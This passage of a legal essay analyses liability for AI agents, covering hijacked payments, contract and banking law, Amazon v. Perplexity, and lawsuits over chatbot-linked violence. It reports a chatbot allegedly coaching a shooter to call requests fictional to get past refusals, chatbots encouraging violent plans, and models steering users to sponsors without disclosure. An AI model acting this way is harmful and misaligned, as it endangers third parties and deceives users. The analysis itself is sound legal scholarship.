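Providers most need to fix problems quickly after the first complaint. A user who loses $700 to a page planted to hijack the agent can't warn other users, but the provider can block the page for everyone. A provider might reasonably miss a new trick once, but it will find it much harder to show that it took reasonable care if it learns of the trick and does nothing for a month.

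### Is the booking binding?

The hotel will say it has a contract with the user, and it is probably right. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include AI. Two programs can make a contract under UETA even if no person reviews what they did. The Act treats a program as the tool of the person using it, so a booking by the user's agent counts as the user's own.

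Every state except New York has adopted UETA. Federal law also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, so the hotel's location probably doesn't change the result.

UETA lets people escape some mistaken transactions. The usual wording, as in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers a mistake "made by the individual" while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The typical case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website with no confirmation page. The seller can't use its terms to take this right away.

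The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* is too generous to users in most states when it reads the rule as letting them escape an agent's transactions if they had no chance to correct an error. The rule's official commentary limits it to human mistakes, and in New York the mistake was the agent's. The user could argue that their vague instruction was a human error made while dealing with the provider's agent, but they want to cancel the contract with the hotel, and the agent was acting for them in that transaction. The hotel's website probably also showed a confirmation page, though only the agent saw it.

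A user in Nevada has a somewhat better argument. Section 719.270 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Effect of change or error*, leaves out the words "by the individual", so it might cover an error that a user's agent makes while dealing with a hotel's booking system. Even there, the hotel's confirmation page would probably defeat the claim.

Under another part of UETA, if both sides agree to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one side follows it, that side can escape any human or machine error the procedure would have caught. If the user and the hotel had agreed to check every booking against a signed price limit, and only the hotel skipped the check, the user could cancel a booking that exceeded the limit. Signed mandates like Google's could serve as such a procedure, but only if they contain a limit and both parties have agreed to use them.

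Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. It seldom lets one side cancel a contract because of its own mistake unless the other side had reason to know about the mistake. A hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake when someone books a suite at the normal price, but it might if an agent booked 40 suites for one guest.

### Can the user get the money back from the bank?

Contract law offers little help with the hijacked payment. The user could cancel any supposed deal with the stranger because of the fraud, but the stranger is unlikely to return the money. A claim against the user's bank is more promising.

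The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers who pay by debit card or bank transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, as *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* explains. Consumers can lose at most $50 if they report the problem within two business days, and generally at most $500 after that. They can lose more if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act sets the limit at $50.

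A user who promptly reports the $700 payment gets at least $650 back if it was unauthorised, but may get nothing if it was authorised.

Regulation E protects consumers less when they share their cards. If a consumer gives a card to a relative who then spends more than agreed, the consumer has to pay until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to agents and describes the division of losses between users and their banks as largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association disagrees, arguing in a paper on agentic payments that it is uncertain how the existing rules apply, partly because nobody knows whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to make payments.

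This disagreement hardly matters for the New York booking, because the user is responsible for the overspending whether the agent counts as a person to whom the user gave the card or only as a tool the user paid with. The user's remaining argument is that Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, which Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) mentions as a risk for banks. This argument will probably fail because the bank sent the right amount to the right hotel.

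The disagreement does matter for the hijacked payment. Banks generally have to refund a transfer when a thief obtains someone's login and makes the payment, but not when the thief tricks the account holder into making it. A hijacked agent falls between these cases, because the thief tricks the software without the user's knowledge. The user can argue that the stranger started the payment and that they never gave the stranger a card, while the bank can argue that the order came from an agent the user had authorised. The user has the better argument, since they made no decision that the thief could have influenced, but Chargeflow found no official guidance on the question in November 2026.

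The provider might owe the refund itself. The CFPB, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that the rule's definition of a "financial institution" includes any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that builds its own wallet could meet this definition, but one that stores a card issued by someone else probably would not.

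Card networks have begun to write their own rules. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "agentic payment provider". They also require the provider to follow only the cardholder's criteria and to keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. A private rule cannot remove federal consumer protections, but it may encourage merchants and banks to reject disputes that the law leaves open, and few users will sue over a $700 loss.

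British law is more favourable to users. Payment companies usually bear the loss from unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The Treasury has asked whether the rules need to change for agents, but it had not published its response by mid-November.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user's permission can let an agent spend the user's money, but it doesn't oblige a shop to deal with the agent. Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon says the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. It is suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

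On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on agents and the hacking law.

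The appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool and held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. This reasoning depends on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions for navigating the site, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon had also warned that the assistant might not find customers the best price or product, but the court considered this weak evidence of the kind of harm that would justify an injunction.

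Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling was only a prediction about who would probably win, and that the result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its provider's servers. The ruling also left contract and tort claims open, so it does not protect a provider whose agent carelessly wastes a user's money.

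On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to change its decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No ruling on the new complaint had been reported by early December.

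Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon tells Muse users that access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If, as the appeals court reasoned, the user is the one entering the shop, the user may also be breaking its rules, and could lose an account or a refund because of how a provider built its agent. A careful provider would check whether a shop allows agents before sending one there, or at least warn the user.

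However, calling the agent a tool doesn't excuse its developer. An electric saw is also a tool, and its manufacturer may be liable if a defect injures the owner.

### How to divide the loss

Negligence law can split a loss between a careless provider and a careless user. Most American states reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the blame, a rule called comparative fault. If a jury found the user 25% responsible for the New York booking because the request was vague, the user would recover $1,200 of the $1,600. Many states award nothing to a plaintiff who was mostly to blame, and a few award nothing to one who was even slightly at fault.

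The economic loss rule will usually bar the user's negligence claim before a court considers comparative fault. But it would matter if an agent's mistake damaged property or injured someone, or if courts came to recognise a duty to protect users' money.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes dividing responsibility between users and developers according to how independently the agent works. On its five-level scale, users remain largely responsible for agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision. Responsibility shifts towards developers at the middle levels, and developers bear most of it at the top. Interface borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car when the car is driving itself.

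This fits the New York booking fairly well, because an agent that chooses and pays for a hotel by itself leaves the user little control. But a provider could lower its agent's rated level by adding a confirmation button that most users press without reading. The scale is also less informative about hijacking, because even an agent that does one narrow task can be hijacked if it reads web pages and has access to money.

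*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes that users' responsibility depend on how well they can understand the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate would bear some responsibility for relying on it, while users of a system too complex to understand would bear less. Developers would carry most of the responsibility because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply and can spread the cost through their prices.

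Herbosch's approach distinguishes between the two failures better than Interface's does. Anyone can see that "good" might mean expensive, so the user should bear part of the loss in the New York example. But few people know what planted instructions are, and even an expert can't inspect every page the agent reads. Providers may try to shift responsibility to users with warnings. Users who read that "agents may follow malicious content" learn that a risk exists but not how to avoid it, so such warnings should shift very little responsibility.

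Herbosch also suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases for when nobody can tell whether more care would have prevented the harm. The court would award the loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. If a confirmation screen would have caught 30% of errors like the New York booking, the user would recover $480. Under the ordinary rule the user would get nothing, because the screen probably wouldn't have helped.

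The IMDA paper compares liability for fault with strict liability. It reports discussions among more than 20 Singapore lawyers, academics and officials about a computer-operating agent that ignored its instructions and caused losses to outsiders. Most thought contract and negligence law could deal with many such cases, perhaps with some changes. But under negligence law, the victim would have to find out which company was at fault, and might lose the case if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

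Strict liability would spare victims that search and leave the companies to argue among themselves. The group worried that strict liability might have no clear limits and might encourage people to be careless because someone else would pay. The paper recommends neither system.

The concern that refunds would make users careless is serious when instructions are vague. If providers had to refund every disappointing hotel booking, users would have no reason to set a price limit, and everyone would pay higher subscription fees. The concern is much weaker for hijacking, which even careful users can do little to prevent. The fairest rule would probably make providers cover losses from misunderstandings only when they are at fault, but refund hijacked payments without proof of fault. Users could bear the first $50, as they do with stolen cards, which would give them a reason to report problems quickly.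 The provider could then try to recover money from the model developer or the website.

### How far terms of service can shift the loss

A provider's terms may say that users are responsible for everything the agent buys. American courts often enforce such terms when the loss is only money, since they generally let people decide by contract who bears a financial risk. They are less willing to enforce them when the provider was grossly negligent or someone was injured. They can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair to someone who had no real choice. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on users might be unconscionable.

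The IMDA paper warns that if the market decides who bears the loss, consumers may accept most of the risk. Standard terms already create this problem, but agents make it worse because they can do more damage and their faults are harder to prove. In the New York case, a term limiting the provider's liability to one month's subscription fee could leave the user with $20 towards a loss of $1,600.

Users keep some rights whatever the terms say. A provider can't make them waive the limits on their losses from unauthorised payments or UETA's rule on human errors. The proposed AI AGENT Act would also ban some waivers. In Britain, a business that provides a service to consumers cannot exclude its obligation to use reasonable care and skill. Under the EU's Digital Fairness Act proposal, using an agent would not waive a consumer's rights, even if the consumer has turned off every confirmation.

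Terms of service bind only the people who agree to them, so a hotel whose booking system the agent damages can still sue the provider. Some terms may therefore require the user to reimburse the provider for such claims. That would be particularly hard to justify after a hijacking, since it would make the victim pay for an attack that the provider was better able to stop.

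## What must a developer do about people who use an agent to hurt others?

The provider's terms of service don't bind people harmed by someone else's agent, but negligence law ordinarily imposes no duty to control a stranger's conduct or to protect people from it, even when this would be easy. For example, someone who overhears two men planning a robbery commits no tort by doing nothing.

People suing AI companies over violence and stalking mostly blame chatbot conversations, not agents. An agent makes the problem worse because it could send a stalker's messages itself, even while he slept.

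### Exceptions to the ordinary rule

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad, and Poddar killed her that October after she came home.

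In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sue. It held that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. The duty came from the therapist's special relationship with the patient. The campus police had no such relationship with the patient, Poddar, or with Tarasoff, so they owed her no duty.

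California has since limited the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A later statute limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

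A chatbot's provider resembles a therapist in some ways. Users confide in the chatbot for months, and the provider can read what they write and block their access. But a therapist is trained to judge whether patients are dangerous and chooses to treat each one, while a provider may have hundreds of millions of users. California's Supreme Court has also refused to impose a therapist's duty on church counsellors whose client killed himself. A court would therefore have to extend *Tarasoff* considerably to cover a general-purpose assistant, though less to cover an app marketed as a therapist.

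Negligent entrustment may suit these cases better. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable to the people the friend hits if the lender knew, or had reason to know, that the friend was unfit to drive. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a store could also be liable under this rule for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. An AI company supplies its product continuously, so it may learn that a customer is dangerous while it can still cut off access. But the rule developed in cases about physical objects and physical injuries, and a court may hesitate to apply it to an online account.

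The ordinary rule also doesn't protect defendants who helped to create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station was liable because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. Plaintiffs who say that a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions can make a similar argument. The argument is much weaker when the user only looked up facts. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, even though criminal use of guns is foreseeable.

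### When a criminal's choice breaks the chain

A company that breached a duty may still argue that the criminal's own decision caused the harm. Courts tend to accept this argument when the crime was a surprise, and to reject it when the defendant was careless precisely because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries can't escape liability by blaming the next burglar, because the purpose of a lock is to keep burglars out.

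An AI company's own warnings affect whether it can call a user's violence unforeseeable. It can hardly do so if its systems flagged the user for planning violence, but it can if he only asked one ordinary question about knives.

The plaintiff must also show that the company's carelessness helped cause the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects this issue to decide negligence claims. In California, the carelessness must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but need not be the only cause. An English criminal case shows how a chatbot's words might meet that test. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion that he was an assassin who planned to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in royal grounds. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the judge found that the encouragement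 was part of the reason for his crime but did not focus on the company's liability.

It is harder to prove that a company's failure to call the police made a difference, because the plaintiff has to show what the police would have done. In *Tarasoff*, the police had already detained Poddar and released him.

### Doe v. OpenAI

A woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings about her former boyfriend. The account below comes from *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint her lawyers at Edelson PC filed in April. Doe had not seen his chat logs, so the complaint relies on documents and emails he sent her.

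After months of using GPT-4o, the man believed that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychologist. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and it upheld the decision the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her, and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. The man began threatening her. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon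 and communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but later ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer ban. This was an emergency order to protect Doe while the case began. Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty or had breached one.

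Mubasher, a commentator quoted by Twomey, thinks the decision to restore the account will be especially hard to defend because a person made it "with full information". But no one has yet proved how much the reviewer knew. Doe's lawyers say the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The screenshot showing those titles dates from about 25 September, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the reviewer may never have seen them. Doe's report to the company in November is stronger evidence, since it described who was in danger and why.

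Her injuries may be a bigger problem for her claim than the question of what OpenAI knew. She claims severe distress and damage to her reputation and career, but negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical harm. The threats might bring her within the exception for people put in physical danger by someone's carelessness, but she would then have to connect the threats to OpenAI's conduct.

### The Adams killing and an alleged poisoning

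In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, as Fortune (2025) reported. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoia and helped direct it at his mother. His estate separately sued OpenAI in federal court.

In the April 2026 ruling that let both cases proceed, Judge Richard Seeborg doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Whether the model encouraged violence toward others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI may have known more about one risk than the other. Seeborg did not rule on liability, but his reasoning suggests that evidence about suicidal users,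 the focus of most existing lawsuits, may not be enough to prove that a killing was foreseeable.

In *Gates v. OpenAI*, filed on 5 November 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he claims she asked about oleander, a poisonous plant, and said she feared her husband might feed it to her. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy, the chatbot allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence, so Gates will have to prove there was a plot before he can blame OpenAI for it. The company says it has banned the user and given information to the police.

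### Tumbler Ridge

The largest group of claims comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

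Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The victims argue that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter's chats. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss their suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company's reasons include the role of local police, mental health treatment and gun regulation in the case. OpenAI might also use these facts to dispute causation, by arguing that others were better able to stop the shooter.

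On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release, five days later, of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that conversations about making weapons will stay sealed for now. Corley was ruling on public access to evidence, not on whether OpenAI should have called the police. She did say that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

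The plaintiffs' strongest fact is that OpenAI had already judged the account dangerous enough to ban. The lack of an identifiable target may be their weakest point. If the user never named the school or a victim, *Thompson* would be a serious obstacle under California law, at least to a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody. A claim that OpenAI should have told the police may be easier to defend, because telling the police doesn't require knowing who the victim will be.

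In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the broader argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff may be able to answer the duty argument with the Florida rule that Judge Conway used in *Garcia*, under which creating a foreseeable risk is enough to establish a duty. She would still have to prove that the company's conduct contributed to the shooting.

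### Refusing and detecting

How sure a company should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It should be surer before reporting a user, since a wrong report could bring armed police to the user's home, than before refusing a request, where a mistake might annoy a novelist.

OpenAI's usage policies already forbid threats, harassment and the profiling of private individuals. Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI has weakened its instructions to the model. They say it instructed the model in its 2022 guidelines to refuse harmful content and reject false premises, but in later versions to stay in the conversation.

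Refusing to discuss whole topics would hurt many honest users. A parent with an oleander in the garden has good reason to ask how poisonous it is. Almost nobody has a good reason to want a clinical-looking score of an ex-girlfriend's integrity, so refusing that request would hurt very few honest users. A provider can also be stricter about what its agent does than about what it writes. The agent could help a novelist write a threatening letter for a story, but refuse to email it to a real person.

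A month of requests may reveal much about a user's intent that a single request often would not. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. An agent's provider could look for similar patterns in users' requests, such as repeated attempts to contact someone who has blocked them. The company that trained the underlying model may see only scattered requests from the provider's servers.

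Screening all users for the few who are planning serious violence produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 million people use an agent and 100 of them are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90 of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. If the provider reported every flagged user to the police, fewer than one report in 100 would identify an actual planner.

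Suppose human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80% of the real cases. The police would get about 172 reports, and 72 would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why reviewers are worth paying for. Review also intrudes on privacy, since employees would read the conversations of 10,000 harmless people. Even then, 28 of the planners would go unreported.

Acting on a victim's report, like Doe's, requires much less intrusion because it directs the company to one account. Some reports will be malicious, and a former partner could try to get an innocent person banned. Care would therefore require the company to review the account promptly rather than ban it automatically.

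The *Tarasoff* standard covers dangers a therapist should have recognized, as well as those the therapist did recognize, so an AI provider held to it couldn't avoid liability by not checking for threats. But AI providers have no established professional standards for predicting violence, so a jury would have to decide how much checking was reasonable.

### Suspending an account

OpenAI bans users who break its rules and lets them appeal, as it did with Doe's former boyfriend. A mistaken ban can deprive someone of a tool they need for work, and a deluded user may take it as proof of persecution. A short suspension during an investigation does much less harm. Before restoring an account flagged for violence, a careful company would have a second reviewer check the decision and record the reasons.

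A ban is also easy to evade, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows. A provider could block new accounts that use the same phone number or payment card. Checking every user's identity would be more effective, but it would end anonymous use for millions of people to stop a few. It would be easier to justify stricter checks only for accounts that resemble one banned for planning violence.

### Warning the target and telling the police

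OpenAI's August 2025 announcement mentioned referrals to the police but no plan to warn the people users threaten. A company may not know which "Sarah" a user means or how to reach her. If it guesses wrong, it frightens a stranger and reveals the user's private thoughts. Warning is most useful when the company can identify the target and she doesn't know of the danger. Doe already knew and needed OpenAI to act on the account.

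The company said in the same announcement that it may tell the police when reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Altman's apology suggests that OpenAI would now report an account like Van Rootselaar's.

Imminence alone is a poor test for when to report a user to the police. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a company that waited for signs that an attack was days away might have had nothing to report in June. California's rule for therapists depends instead on whether the threat is serious and the victim identifiable. That would help in cases like Doe's but could miss a plan to attack an unnamed school. A better rule might be to report a serious threat when there is also some sign of preparation, such as acquiring a weapon, even if the user hasn't named a victim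 or a date.

Privacy law leaves developers some room to report threats. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what email and similar services can disclose, but it allows disclosure in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, companies can report threats more freely, but users have less protection against companies sharing their conversations for worse reasons.

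The most serious risk of reporting threats is that people who have violent thoughts may stop talking about them. The dissent in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would avoid treatment. In a 2014 paper comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of patients' threats had increased homicides by about 5%. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways. Talking to a chatbot also isn't treatment, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion may be worse than no listener. Still, the finding is a good reason to report only serious threats and to tell users in advance what the company will report.

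### When users get around the safeguards

Companies often argue that they aren't responsible when a user deliberately defeats their safeguards. The strength of this defence should depend on how hard the safeguards were to defeat. A gun owner has probably taken reasonable care if a thief had to drill open the safe, but hasn't if the key was left in the door.

A chatbot that drops its refusal when the user says the request is for a story is like a house with the key left in the door. Developers have known about this trick for years, so they can foresee it and test for it. Mother Jones magazine reported that ChatGPT itself advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that she thought of a way around its precautions herself.

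*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making it a crime for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. This might deter some people, but it would not compensate victims, and a user's guilt doesn't show that the developer was careful.

A safeguard that looks strong can still fail against a persistent user. Suppose it blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding. If the provider locks the account after ten refusals, the chance falls to just under 10%, but someone with five accounts still has a chance of about 40%.

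A developer that wants credit for its safeguards should have to show how well they hold up against someone who keeps trying to get past them. Its own test records would be the best evidence. A jury could reasonably excuse the developer if a skilled team needed several weeks to break the safeguards, but the user's cleverness would be a weak defense if the company's testers broke them in an afternoon and it released the agent anyway.

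## Should an agent's provider owe loyalty as well as care?

An agent can shop competently and still cost its user money for its provider's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but pays the higher price because that seller has a deal with the agent's provider. The user gets the right item within budget and may never learn about the lower price.

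A duty of care gives this user little protection, because the purchase looks competently made and the lost $25 is a pure economic loss. Consumer protection law works best if the provider has advertised its agent as impartial, as LendEDU did with its loan rankings.

### What loyalty adds

A duty of loyalty is an obligation to act in another person's interest and not to profit at their expense. Human agents owe it to the people they act for. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, someone sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the buyer was willing to pay that much.

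A duty of care concerns how well an agent chooses. Loyalty also requires it to choose in the user's interests, which doesn't always mean choosing the cheapest option. Suppose a person tells an agent to spend up to $100 on getting a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 because UPS seems more reliable. If UPS had secretly paid the agent, the same choice would breach its duty of loyalty.

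The remedies differ too. According to Cheong, Hua and colleagues in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a disloyal human agent may have to give up any profit from the breach as well as compensate for the loss. In the $450 case, if the seller paid the provider $30 for the sale, a provider that had to refund only the user's $25 would still make $5.

A person can breach a duty of loyalty without causing the other party a loss. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using a client's confidential information, which breaches the duty even if the client is no worse off.

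Existing law probably doesn't impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to extend agency law to these companies, because that law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They conclude that the duty needs a statute or regulation. Lange's duty to investigate hidden harms faces the same obstacle.

Companies could accept a duty of loyalty by contract, but the largest ones haven't. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no promise of loyalty in any of them. Yet companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm might lose legal privilege over its communications with clients. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* suggests that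 loyalty could become a selling point for consumer agents too. That would be easier if consumers could tell whether an agent that is advertised as loyal really is, but they can't negotiate the contract or demand an audit as a law firm can.

### How often models favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help imaginary customers choose flights. They told each model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. In one experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

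On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off customers and 49% of disadvantaged ones. A rich customer may mind the extra cost less, but a loyal agent shouldn't overcharge customers for being rich, just as a lawyer can't overcharge a client for that reason.

The models also tended not to disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time, although Claude favoured the sponsor less often. Some models also promoted harmful services. When a sponsor offered predatory loans, GPT-5.1 recommended them 71% of the time.

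These models are about a year old. In the more recent test by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed a hidden sales goal, but the Gemini models usually did when told to. So a model's training can't always protect users from a provider's commercial instructions.

It is less clear how much such steering harms people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose eBooks, some of them randomly marked as sponsored. Many more people chose a sponsored book when an AI promoted it in conversation than when it only appeared prominently in search results. But when people could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant evidence that those the AI had persuaded valued their books less. A court applying a duty of care might therefore find no injury, but the adviser's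 secret work for the seller would be enough to breach a duty of loyalty.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

Telling users about the commission would be the simplest remedy. Genasci Smith and colleagues support disclosure but argue that it doesn't remove the conflict. It helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. People use agents largely to save time and attention. They may never see the options the agent rejected, and an agent with enough autonomy may buy without showing them anything first.

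This argument is strong against a general notice such as "we may earn a commission", which gives the user no information about the $425 offer, but weaker against a specific message. If the agent reported that the same item cost $25 less elsewhere, most users would take the lower price. But a provider that sent that message would lose most of the sales the seller was paying for, so few providers will send it voluntarily.

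Users who suspect that an agent favours sponsored products can do something about it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 12 models, a short extra request from the user removed this bias in every model, except for harmful sponsored products. The result suggests that steering is easy to prevent, but a provider could include the same request in its own instructions instead of leaving each user to discover it.

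Labels can also encourage disguised advertising. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" but favour products that the platform endorses. Sellers therefore have a reason to stop buying labelled advertisements and pay instead for endorsements that look independent.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose three obligations beyond disclosure. Companies could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial transactions.

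The brief would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already owe fiduciary duties to patients and clients. Starting there makes the proposal easier to adopt, but at least at first it leaves out ordinary shopping and travel, including the brief's own example of a disloyal agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

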